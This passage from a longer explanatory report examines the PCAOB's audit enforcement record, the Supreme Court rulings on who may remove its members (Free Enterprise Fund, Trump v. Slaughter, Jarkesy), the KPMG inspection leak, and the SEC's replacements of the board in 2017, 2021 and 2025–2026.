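But the SEC brought only two cases against auditors in 2025, the fewest in any year since 2018. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, makes the SEC's contested cases more expensive because it must now go to court to seek fines for securities fraud. If the PCAOB cuts back before the SEC has built its own programme, some auditors may escape discipline by either regulator. The board member who favoured a larger role for the SEC gave the same warning, and wanted the new arrangements to "let nothing fall through the cracks".

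### Lax, petty or lenient on purpose

POGO attributed the low number of sanctions to the board being too soft on the firms it oversees. The rise under Williams partly supports this. When the board looked harder, it found more than twice as many audit cases a year, and auditors had probably not suddenly become that much worse. More money and better access to foreign firms also helped the board find cases. Christina Ho and other critics of Williams disagree with POGO about how many of the extra cases were worth bringing, which can't be determined from the count.

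They think the board pursued minor infractions because these were easy to prove. More than a third of its actions from 2022 to 2024 came from sweeps, in which staff investigate several firms at once for the same possible violation. Ho (2026) notes in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* that some of these sweeps concerned Form AP, on which a firm names the partner who led an audit. Ho adds in the article on Zhen Hui that some Form AP violations harmed no investors.

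This explains part of the rise in cases but almost none of the rise in penalties, because the registration, reporting and non-cooperation cases brought in only about 1 percent of the money under Williams. Excluding sweeps, the board completed fewer than 31 actions a year from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 it disclosed no sweeps and completed 37 actions, so the fall in actions that year may have come entirely from the kind of case the critics wanted it to drop.

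A more favourable explanation for the low number of sanctions is that the board would rather have firms fix problems than punish them. The Act encourages this approach by keeping criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects the problems. William Ryan, then the enforcement division's chief counsel, told an accountants' conference in December 2025 that the division declines to discipline auditors who pose no significant risk to investors. Forman and Karageorge report that he also wanted staff to consider the "real-world consequences" for the people they charge, especially in close cases.

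The record suggests that the board does not have to choose between fining firms and making them improve. In 2022 it ordered about 64 percent of the firms it sanctioned in audit cases to make improvements, such as changing their procedures or retraining staff. The share had risen to 82 percent by 2025, and the board imposed its largest fines during the same years. A small number of sanctions could still be a sign of success if firms do correct their work. But to show that correction works better without punishment, researchers would have to compare how much sanctioned and unsanctioned firms with similar deficiencies improved.

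A change of priorities doesn't easily explain the drop in cases in 2026 either. Of the 33 audit cases in 2025, 22 alleged breaches of auditing standards. Not all were serious, but a board that had only stopped pursuing late forms should still be completing about 20 audit cases a year. The PCAOB issued two orders in the first half of 2026, both before the new board took office. Staff departures and the change of leadership may have delayed cases that will appear later. If 2027 brings equally few orders, lax enforcement will be the more likely explanation.

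### Cases missing from the count

Researchers can count only the cases that end in a published order, so dropped, pending and failed cases are left out. The board completed 88 actions across 2024 and 2025, and 87 of them were settlements. Either very few auditors now contest their cases, or some contested cases are still under way and hidden from the public.

Because cases can take years, it is also risky to credit or blame a chair for the total in any one year. Williams's staff probably began most of the cases that the board finished in the months after she left, just as she inherited some from her predecessors. But a chair can affect the count immediately, because the board must approve every settlement. The gap in early 2026 could mean that staff had opened fewer investigations the year before, that the new members were slow to approve settlements, or that they rejected some, and the board's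 website would look the same in each case.

Fines also understate how severely the board treats individuals. The 12 people it sanctioned in audit cases in 2025 paid a total of $375,000, but it barred 11 of them from auditing listed companies and broker-dealers, three permanently. For a partner whose career consists of such audits, a bar can cost far more in lost income than the median fine of $29,000.

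## Who may remove the board's members under the Constitution

The SEC can dismiss a PCAOB member without giving a reason, although Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to prevent this. The SEC gained this power in June 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the members' protection against dismissal was unconstitutional. A ruling in June 2026 has probably given the president the same power over SEC commissioners. Audit firms have also gone to court to argue that the board should not judge them.

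### A Nevada firm sues the board

PCAOB inspectors criticised the audits of Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, and the board opened a formal investigation. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged, then sued the board. They asked a federal court to declare the board unconstitutional and stop it from using its powers. The investigation never produced a sanction.

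The Justice Department joined the case to defend the Act. It argued that the firm had sued too early and should first have defied a demand for documents, accepted the penalty and appealed. The Supreme Court refused to make a firm risk a severe penalty to find out whether its regulator was lawful. Accounting firms have since also challenged the board in federal court while their disciplinary cases are still pending.

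Both sides agreed that the board counts as part of the government under the Constitution, even though the Act calls it a private corporation. This was hard to deny given the board's powers. For example, anyone who wilfully breaks a board rule commits a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

The dispute was over the Act's limits on dismissing board members. The SEC could dismiss a member only for wilfully violating the Act, securities law or the board's rules, for wilfully abusing authority, or for failing without excuse to enforce the rules. It could not, for example, have dismissed a member for cheating on taxes. The SEC also had to hold a formal hearing first, and the member could challenge the result in court.

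The president was also thought to be able to dismiss SEC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", although the law that created the SEC has no provision on removing them. Lawyers had inferred this protection from *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld it for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both sides in the 2010 case accepted that SEC commissioners had it, and the Court decided the case on that assumption.

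### Why two protections were too many

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out. No president can do this alone, so Roberts reasoned that presidents must be able to hold executive officials accountable, if necessary by dismissing them.

The Court had allowed exceptions before, but in each case the official had only one layer of protection from removal. The president, or someone the president could dismiss at will, decided whether there was cause to remove the official.

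The decision to remove a PCAOB member belonged to SEC commissioners, who were themselves protected from removal. If a president thought a board member was neglecting the job, the commissioners might honestly conclude that the member's conduct did not meet the Act's strict standard, and the president could not dismiss them for disagreeing. The president also could not fairly blame the commissioners for the board's policies, because they could not dismiss a member over policy. Voters who disliked what the board did would not know whom to hold responsible. Roberts also worried that the layers of protection could keep multiplying. When the justices asked, the government's lawyer would not say that even five layers would be too many.

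The Justice Department answered that the SEC already controlled the board's budget, rules and sanctions, so it hardly mattered whether the SEC could dismiss the members. Roberts thought that cutting the whole board's budget was a poor way to deal with one bad member. He also noted that the Act gave the SEC no effective power to start, stop or change a particular investigation. That was a fair reading of the Act, but his ruling made the point less important, because the SEC can now dismiss members who refuse to drop a case, even though it still cannot order the board to drop one.

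### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the board members' protection made almost no difference to the president's power. He considered four situations:

- **The president and the SEC both want to keep a member.** Nobody needs the power to dismiss.
- **The president wants the member out, but the SEC does not.** The commissioners can refuse whether or not the member is protected, because the president cannot dismiss them for refusing.
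- **The SEC wants the member out, but the president does not.** The protection helps the president by making it harder for the SEC to act.
- **Both want the member out.** The protection stops them unless they have good cause.

Breyer concluded that ending the members' protection from removal while keeping the commissioners' "accomplishes virtually nothing". Roberts replied that the members' protection gave the commissioners an excuse to refuse a president who wanted a member removed, since they could find that the law's conditions for removal were not met. Breyer doubted that the commissioners needed an excuse, because their own protection already let them refuse.

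Breyer's argument is strong when the president and the SEC disagree. But they often agree, because a new president chooses the SEC's chair and usually soon has a sympathetic majority there. When they agreed, only the protection Roberts struck down kept board members in their jobs. The SEC replaced the board's leaders in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time after a change of president.

Breyer also thought Congress had good reasons for protecting the members. They judge disciplinary cases, and the Court had long let Congress protect officials who act partly as judges. If the SEC can dismiss members at will, an accused auditor may wonder whether they would dare to clear a firm the SEC wanted punished. Breyer added that the members' work was technical and that nobody in Congress had seen a constitutional problem when it passed the Act almost unanimously.

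His warning about the wider consequences was more speculative. He listed 573 senior officials at 48 agencies whose job security the ruling might threaten. Roberts answered that none of them were in the same position as the board's members, and that the decision cast no doubt on the ordinary civil service.

### The board survives

The plaintiffs wanted to shut the board down. The Court instead struck down only the members' unconstitutional protection from removal, because it saw no sign that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could dismiss. The plaintiffs won a declaration that the protection was invalid, and the board kept operating as before.

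The Court said Congress could choose a different solution, such as letting the president dismiss members directly or reducing the board to a panel that only makes recommendations, but Congress has done neither.

The ruling also strengthened the legal basis for the members' appointments. Under the Constitution, the head of a department may appoint only "inferior officers", whose work is supervised by officials the Senate has confirmed. The plaintiffs argued that board members were too powerful to qualify. The Court disagreed, partly because the SEC could now dismiss them at will. If Congress again gave members strong protection from dismissal, it might therefore have to require the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them.

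### *Slaughter* and the SEC's commissioners

Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2010 that the Supreme Court was not questioning protections against dismissal in general, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that struck down the best known of them.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

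The 1935 decision treated the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and so not truly executive. Roberts called this view almost fictional. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. He considered all of these executive powers, so Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the people who use them.

Two justices had worked on the PCAOB case before they joined the Supreme Court. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, had dissented when his appeals court upheld the board in 2008. Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Slaughter*, had defended the board's structure as the government's lawyer, according to the Supreme Court's docket for the 2010 case, *No. 08-861*.

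Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB was a party to *Slaughter*, so its effect on them is partly a matter of inference:

- **Decided:** The president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will.
- **Very likely:** The president can also dismiss SEC commissioners at will. The SEC has the same three powers as the FTC, and no statute says that its commissioners are protected.
- **Undecided:** The president may or may not be able to dismiss a PCAOB member directly, without going through the SEC.

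The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court left open whether presidents can personally dismiss inferior officers appointed by a department head. Under an old rule, whoever appoints an officer can also dismiss them unless a statute says otherwise. The Court relied on that rule in 2010 when it gave the SEC the power to dismiss PCAOB members. But some of the language in *Slaughter* is broad enough to support a president who wanted to bypass the SEC's commissioners.

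The table shows how the chain of removal has changed.

| Who dismisses whom | Before June 2010 | June 2010 to June 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President dismisses an SEC commissioner | Only for cause (assumed) | Only for cause (assumed) | At will (very likely) |
| SEC dismisses a PCAOB member | Only for cause, after a hearing | At will | At will |
| President dismisses a PCAOB member directly | No | No | Undecided |

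A president who wants to remove a board member can now ask the SEC commissioners to do it and can probably dismiss any who refuse. New commissioners need the Senate's approval, but the president may not have to wait for them if the remaining commissioners are willing to act. Direct removal by the president would be quicker and would not require the commissioners to vote, but it might not often change the outcome.

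### Whether the board could claim an exception

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, which arose from President Trump's attempt to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection from removal without cause. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts as relying on the country's "tradition of central banking protected from political interference".

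Even this protection may be limited. According to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, the Court found that the administration had denied Cook due process but did not define what counts as cause for dismissing a governor.

The PCAOB cannot easily claim the same exception. Roberts traced the Federal Reserve's special position to the first national banks, founded soon after the Constitution. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, and in *Free Enterprise Fund* the Court counted the lack of historical precedent against the board.

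The Supreme Court left open whether its rule covers "some functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". The board's defenders might argue that overseeing auditors is one of them, since the accounting profession regulated itself until 2002. But the PCAOB can demand documents from firms and punish them under federal law, which looks much more like the work of the FTC than that of the old Public Oversight Board, which could not issue a subpoena or fine anyone.

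The Court may also allow removal protection for bodies that only investigate and report. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* suggests the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which studies industrial accidents, as a likely example. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in *Slaughter*, listed it among the agencies that would probably lose their independence. If Sidley is right, a PCAOB that only inspected firms and published its findings might qualify, but it would have to give up its power to discipline auditors and write binding standards. Christina Ho's proposal to move enforcement to the SEC would remove only the disciplinary power, and the board would still write standards.

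*Slaughter* also weakens the original objection to the board. Roberts's 2010 opinion struck down the members' protection from removal because the commissioners above them were protected too. If the president can now dismiss commissioners at will, protecting board members would create only one layer of protection, as in the older cases the Court had approved. Congress could pass the old clause again on that theory.

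PCAOB members probably would not qualify for the exception that lets Congress protect some inferior officers from at-will removal, because they set the auditing standards for every listed company in the country. According to the Congressional Research Service, even before *Slaughter* the Supreme Court had narrowed that exception to officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

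### The challenge to in-house discipline

As the president's control over the board grows, auditors have less reason to complain that no accountable official controls it. They can still argue that the board should not act as both prosecutor and judge in the same case. Their best precedent is the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*.

The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud in an in-house proceeding. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they were entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials for the kinds of lawsuit that English common-law courts once heard. The majority reasoned that a fine meant to punish is a remedy those courts would have imposed, and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. The majority did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 case that let a federal agency fine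 employers without a jury for breaking technical safety rules.

PCAOB fines seem to meet the first condition. They punish auditors without compensating investors, since the Act sends the money to accounting scholarships. Whether the board's charges resemble a common-law claim depends on the case. Knowingly signing a false audit opinion looks like fraud, and a careless audit looks like professional negligence, for which clients have long been able to sue. Filing a form late looks more like breaking a technical rule.

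If courts drew the line there, the board could still fine firms in-house for late forms but would need a jury to fine them for the worst audits. Critics already accuse it of pursuing minor infractions because they are easy to prove, and such a ruling would worsen that imbalance. Under section 105 of the Act, the board imposes sanctions itself and has no procedure for asking a jury to do so. It might have to leave serious cases to the SEC, which can sue in federal court.

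*Jarkesy* was about fines, so it does not directly threaten the board's power to bar people or revoke a firm's registration. Bars and revocations are often heavier penalties than fines for a partner or a small firm.

At least three accounting firms or individuals have made these arguments in court. One firm sued in Washington while the board was pursuing a disciplinary case against it. According to Gibson Dunn, the accounting firm claimed that the board's funding, appointments and disciplinary process violated the first three articles of the Constitution, which divide power between Congress, the president and the courts. It also cited the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process, and the Seventh. On 23 September 2025, the board accepted the firm's offer to settle the disciplinary case, and the firm dropped its lawsuit two days later.

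The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on its constitutional claims. Such suits may be hard to bring to a ruling, because a firm with a strong case can use it to bargain for a milder sanction, and the board has good reason to settle with an opponent who might win. Nearly all of the board's recently completed cases ended in settlements.

Two other challenges, both brought under the name "John Doe", were still pending in late 2025. The Act's secrecy rules restrict the board and its staff, not the accused, so they do not obviously require a pseudonym. The plaintiffs probably used one to keep their clients from learning of the charges while they challenged the rest of the system.

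Auditors who win the right to a jury trial might lose the secrecy they now have, because jury trials in federal court are normally public, and so are the complaints that begin them. If the courts applied *Jarkesy* to the board's fines, investors could learn of serious charges at the start of a case, which Senator Reed has tried and failed to achieve through legislation since 2011. An auditor who cares more about secrecy than about having a jury might then prefer to settle, or to accept the board's closed hearing.

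After *Slaughter*, plaintiffs in these lawsuits can no longer argue much from the commissioners' job security, because the commissioners probably have none. But the decision probably helps plaintiffs make other arguments. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that the decision leaves agencies' large powers intact and places them under the president. He urged the Court to restrain those powers in other ways, including through the right to a jury.

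The job protections of the board's hearing officers may also be challenged. SEC regulations require the board to get the SEC's approval before dismissing one, and the Court has not settled how much protection from removal such in-house judges may have. The PCAOB's chief hearing officer, Marc Dorfman, retired around the end of June 2025 after nearly twelve years. Gibson Dunn reported later that year that the board had not named a successor.

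### How much removal decides

In 1935 the Court reasoned that officials cannot be relied on to stand up to someone who can remove them at will. If this is right, the PCAOB lost most of its independence in 2010, and its remaining legal protections matter little.

The board's record of fines does not fit that account very well. From 2005 to 2021, its penalties in audit cases added up to little more than it imposed in an average year under Erica Williams. The members who served before 2010 imposed only part of that total, despite being protected from at-will dismissal. Williams's board imposed its larger penalties even though the SEC could have dismissed her at any time.

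But the SEC's leaders wanted tougher enforcement for most of Williams's term, so she rarely had to defy them. The power to dismiss matters most when the board and the SEC disagree, and she left within months of the SEC getting a chairman who wanted a different policy. An independent board could have kept its policy after the election, but a board whose members the SEC can dismiss will find it hard to keep any policy, strict or lenient, for long against the SEC's wishes.

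Some of the board's other protections depend on members keeping their jobs, and others do not.

| Protection | What is left when members can be dismissed at will |
|---|---|
| Five-year terms | A term lasts only as long as the SEC allows |
| Staggered terms | The SEC can empty several seats at once |
| Limit of three SEC commissioners from one party | The president can probably dismiss the others |
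| Required qualifications and bans on conflicts of interest | Unchanged, and they apply to replacements |
| Accounting support fee | Unchanged, but the SEC still approves the budget |
| Minimum schedule of inspections | Unchanged unless Congress amends the Act |
| Confidential files and closed hearings | Unchanged |

Sotomayor described the first three problems in her dissent, using the FTC as an example. After the president dismissed the Democratic commissioners, the statute still contained its rules on party balance and fixed terms, but they no longer kept anyone from the other party in office.

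The surviving protections limit what any board member can do. New members must still inspect the largest firms every year, and they cannot give a firm's confidential files to the White House simply because it asks. But the rules largely leave members to decide how hard inspectors should look and which cases the board should bring, and the threat of dismissal can influence those decisions.

Before 2025, presidents' reluctance to test the law also helped protect regulators from dismissal. In 2010 Breyer wrote that no president seemed ever to have tested the limits of a for-cause rule by dismissing a commissioner at an independent agency and arguing about the cause. President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions since January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

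Limits on dismissing members would not have protected the board from Congress either. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB, which would have ended every member's job, protected or not. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that agencies shielded from the president often become more obedient to Congress.

Congress could still make the board harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation for more officials, set a minimum number of members for an agency to act, or require more than a bare majority for important decisions. A minimum alone would do little to protect the PCAOB, because the SEC can fill empty seats without Senate approval. Requiring Senate confirmation as well would discourage mass dismissals, because the board could not act until the Senate approved new members. But an administration that wanted weaker oversight of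 auditors might be content with a board that could not act.

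## The board replacements of 2017, 2021 and 2025–2026

The SEC has been able to dismiss PCAOB members at will since 2010, but it first replaced a whole board in 2017, after Donald Trump became president. It replaced most of the board after the White House changed parties in 2021 and again in 2025. None of the three SEC chairs accused an outgoing member of misconduct when announcing these changes.

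Before 2017, board members could usually expect to serve two terms, or at least to finish their current one, according to *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions* (Ho, 2021). A change of party in the White House did not end their service. Charles Niemeier, a founding member whom the SEC appointed under President George W. Bush, stayed until January 2011, two years into the Obama administration, according to the PCAOB's *Former Chairs and Board Members*.

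### The leak of inspection plans to KPMG

In early 2017 the board had a scandal among its own staff. The PCAOB tells a firm which audits it will inspect only shortly beforehand, so that the firm cannot improve the files first. KPMG had done badly in these inspections, with about twice as many criticisms as its competitors in 2014. KPMG began recruiting people from the PCAOB. One of them, Brian Sweet, gave his new bosses the confidential list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2015, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*. David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's audit quality department, had asked for the list.

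Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader still at the PCAOB, passed the lists for 2016 and 2017 to Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB inspections leader who had moved to KPMG. Middendorf and a few colleagues then had the chosen audits secretly reviewed again and gave the partners in charge a false explanation. KPMG improved its working papers and in some cases did audit work it had not done during the original audit.

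The board had passed Wada over for promotion. When he sent Holder a preliminary list in January 2017, he also sent his résumé and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG. The scheme came out later that year, when a KPMG partner reported it after receiving early warning of her own inspection.

A jury convicted Middendorf of wire fraud in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Wire fraud requires the taking of property, but in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property. Prosecutors conceded that their evidence against Middendorf and Wada was no longer sufficient, King & Spalding reported, and in December 2023 the court let them drop both cases. By March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time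 PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served her eight-month sentence. These decisions concerned what the fraud statute covers, not whether the leak happened.

The Act bans board members from taking money from audit firms, but the ban did not cover an inspector who hoped a firm would hire him.

### Clayton fills the expired seats in 2017

Jay Clayton, the SEC chair whom Trump chose in his first term, opened a search for new board members on 11 August 2017. In *James R. Doty, Chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Agrees*, Clayton (2017) said he wanted to bring the board to full strength. One of its five seats was vacant, two members were serving past the end of their terms, and another member's term had two months left. Clayton praised James Doty, who had chaired the board since 2011 and agreed to stay until the SEC found a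 successor.

Some later accounts link the change to the KPMG leak, but Clayton's statement did not mention it. Policy disagreements are another possible motive. *Clayton Appoints New Board to PCAOB* (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, 2017) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that the board had clashed with both the SEC and the audit firms over the pace and emphasis of its rulemaking.

On 12 December the SEC appointed five new members. The chair, William Duhnke, was staff director of the Senate Rules Committee and had worked for Richard Shelby, a Republican senator. WilmerHale's *SEC Appoints New Members of PCAOB* gives the others' jobs at the time:

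- J. Robert Brown was a law professor at the University of Denver.
- Kathleen Hamm advised on securities and financial technology at the consultancy Promontory.
- James Kaiser was a partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers.
- Duane DesParte was the corporate controller of the energy company Exelon.

They replaced Doty, Steven Harris, Jeanette Franzel and Lewis Ferguson. The terms of the first three had expired, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC appoints new chairman and PCAOB members* (2017), so Clayton could change most of the board without dismissing anyone. Ferguson's term had apparently not ended, and it is unclear whether he left by choice. The SEC had never before declined to reappoint members who were eligible for another term.

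Ho judged that three of Clayton's five choices leaned towards the industry and two towards investors. The balance soon shifted. When Hamm, one of the two who leaned towards investors, came up for reappointment, the SEC gave her seat to Rebekah Goshorn Jurata, a Trump White House aide. Kaiser did not want a second term, and in October 2020 the SEC replaced him with Megan Zietsman, the board's chief auditor and a former Deloitte partner. Brown, who had begun to criticise the board for ignoring investors, stepped down in January 2021 because his wife, Allison Herren Lee, had become the SEC's acting chair.

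### Gensler removes Duhnke in 2021

Gary Gensler, President Biden's choice to lead the SEC, took office in April 2021. In May, progressive groups complained to the SEC that Republican appointees held all four occupied seats and that Duhnke's "deliberate inaction" was putting investors in danger. The Act does not require party balance on the board. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders also asked Gensler to replace every member, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC removes head of U.S. accounting regulator*. *SEC Removes PCAOB Chair, Seeks Entirely New Board* (Morrison, 2021) notes that former members of the board's own investor advisory group had just called for reform.

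On 4 June the SEC (2021) removed Duhnke, made DesParte acting chair, and announced it would seek candidates for all five seats, so the three remaining members would have to apply to keep theirs. Gensler said he wanted to put the PCAOB on "a path to better protect investors", but he did not name anything Duhnke had done wrong.

The SEC's two Republican commissioners voted against the decision. Peirce and Roisman (2021), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission's Actions Regarding the PCAOB*, accepted that the SEC had the power to remove members but called its process hasty and "unmoored from any practical standard". They argued that the 2017 replacements were different because most of the members' terms had already expired. In 2021 Duhnke's term had sixteen months left, and the other three members' terms ran until 2023, 2024 and 2025. They warned that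 replacing the board with every new administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms and make the PCAOB look political.

Neither Jurata nor Zietsman applied to keep her seat. They announced in their *Joint Public Statement by Board Members Rebekah Goshorn Jurata and Megan Zietsman* that they would leave by 1 October. The SEC did not appoint anyone until 8 November, so DesParte was the only member for more than five weeks. In *PCAOB Budget Statement*, Peirce (2021) said the removals had "incapacitated" the PCAOB.

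The new chair, Erica Williams, was a litigation partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. She had spent more than a decade at the SEC, where she was deputy chief of staff to three chairs, and had worked in the Obama White House. The other new members were Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner who had advised Senator Jack Reed; Anthony Thompson, the executive director of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission; and Christina Ho, a former Treasury official and former senior manager at Deloitte.

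DesParte kept his seat. Peirce and Roisman supported the new board but objected to how the SEC had removed the old one. When DesParte's term ended in October 2023, the SEC replaced him with George Botic, who had worked at the PCAOB since 2003 and ran its inspections division. Accounting Today's *SEC appoints George Botic to succeed Duane DesParte at PCAOB* described his appointment as the end of the overhaul that Gensler began in 2021.

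### Atkins replaces Williams and most of her board

In June 2024 the SEC gave Williams a second term, due to last until October 2029 (SEC, 2024). She served nine months of it. On 15 July 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC chair in Trump's second term, announced that he had accepted her "offer to resign". Ho (2025) reported in *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* that, according to a person close to the matter, Atkins had asked her to go. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, a Democrat, called it a "compelled resignation" in her *Statement On The Departure Of PCAOB Chair Erica Y. Williams* (2025).

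On 23 July, the day after Williams left, Botic became acting chair and Atkins invited applications for all five seats. In *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process for Five Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Seats*, Atkins (2025) gave cost as his main concern. He said the PCAOB's budget had grown much faster than the SEC's, although the board's mission had not materially changed. He did not discuss Williams's standards or fines, which businesses and audit firms had complained about more loudly than the budget.

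On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members and kept Botic. Only two members lost unexpired terms that day, Stein with nearly nine months left and Thompson with nearly 21. Williams had already resigned. Christina Ho's term had ended in October 2025, and she had decided not to seek another. JD Supra describes the change as the removal of four of the five members, a count that includes Williams and Ho.

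| Member | Background | Term ends in October |
|---|---|---|
| Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, chair | Retired Ernst & Young partner, 40 years at the firm | 2030 |
| Kyle Hauptman | Chair of the National Credit Union Administration, former aide to Senator Tom Cotton | 2029 |
| George Botic | PCAOB staff since 2003, former head of inspections | 2028 |
| Mark Calabria | Economist at the White House budget office, former head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency | 2027 |
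| Steven Laughton | Christina Ho's lawyer at the PCAOB, more than 30 years at the Treasury | 2026 |

Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" in his *Statement On Appointment Of New PCAOB Chairman And Board Members* (2026) and praised the new members for accepting lower pay. Logothetis had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019, early enough to meet the Act's five-year rule for accountants who become chair. The office of the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, ran the selection. Ho (2026) points out in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that Hohl had also spent decades at Ernst & Young.

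Logothetis, Calabria and Laughton took office on 10 February at a ceremony at the SEC. Hauptman could not join them because he was still running the credit union regulator and had to be replaced there first (King & Spalding, 2026). He took office on 10 August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). The board therefore had four members for six months.

Laughton's term ended on 24 October 2026, just over eight months after he joined. In August, Atkins had invited applications for the next term in that seat, which runs to October 2031. Only people who had never been certified public accountants could apply (Ervine, 2026, *SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members*), presumably because Logothetis and Botic fill the board's two places for accountants. Applications closed on 8 September, but no news of an appointment had appeared by early December. Laughton may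 still be serving, since Doty and Christina Ho both stayed on for a time after their terms expired.

### How the three changes compare

| | 2017 | 2021 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's party | Republican | Democratic | Republican |
| SEC chair | Clayton | Gensler | Atkins |
| Seats given to new members | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Members who left before their terms ended | Apparently 1 | 3 | 3 |
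| Months under an acting chair | 0 | 7 | 6.5 |
| New chair's background | Senate Republican aide | SEC and White House lawyer | Audit firm partner |

Each SEC chair started replacing the board within about four months of taking office. Clayton kept Doty as chair until Duhnke started on 2 January 2018, which avoided a period of acting leadership. Gensler and Atkins removed the chair before they had a replacement, so acting chairs led the PCAOB for about a quarter of the time between Duhnke's removal and Logothetis's arrival.

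The board had also had acting chairs for several months in 2003 and in 2005–2006. But an acting chair who knows that the SEC has advertised every seat, including their own, has little reason to start anything that will take years. DesParte and Botic were both accountants and kept their seats when the new members arrived, so the board retained some technical knowledge of its earlier work after each change.

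### What happened to the staggered terms

Gensler and Atkins each appointed four new members within ten months of becoming SEC chair, despite the staggered terms. If Gensler had waited for terms to end, he could have filled Brown's vacant seat at once but would not have had a majority of new members until October 2023. Atkins would not have had one until October 2027.

The six members who left in 2021 and 2025–2026 before their terms ended had about 15 years remaining between them, including more than four for Williams.

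In 2017 the staggered terms failed for another reason. The previous SEC leadership had left one seat empty and let two members stay on after their terms expired, so Clayton had three seats to fill, with a fourth due to open in October. Staggering works only if each SEC fills seats on time. Otherwise, the next leadership makes several years' worth of appointments.

When the SEC replaces the whole board, the new members serve out their predecessors' terms, so their first terms can be short. Thompson joined in January 2022 with less than ten months to serve, and the SEC then gave him a full term. Williams's first term lasted less than three years. Congress designed the terms to make members more secure, but a short first term lets the SEC drop a disappointing new member early by not renewing the appointment.

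### Accountability or a short-lived agenda

Richard Chambers, the former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, calls firing PCAOB members almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair" in CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026). Founding member Daniel Goelzer said in Ho (2025), *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*, that Atkins's plans did not surprise him because the "same sort of housecleaning" had taken place under the first Trump administration and under Biden.

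Replacing the board can be seen as ordinary democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, who chooses the head of the SEC, who chooses people to carry out the president's policy on auditors. Chief Justice Roberts relied on similar reasoning in 2010 when he struck down the board members' job protection. And if Duhnke's critics were right that his board was failing investors, waiting until late 2023 for a new majority would have prolonged the harm. Both parties have used this power, so neither can easily complain that it benefits only the other.

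Accountability works better when officials explain what went wrong, but the three SEC chairs explained very little. Clayton cited the state of the board's seats, and Gensler cited a general aim. Atkins gave a reason outsiders could check, the growth of the PCAOB's budget, but the SEC had approved that budget every year. The most serious known failure inside the PCAOB in this period was the leak to KPMG, which Clayton did not cite. The timing of all three changes matches presidential elections much more closely than anything the board did.

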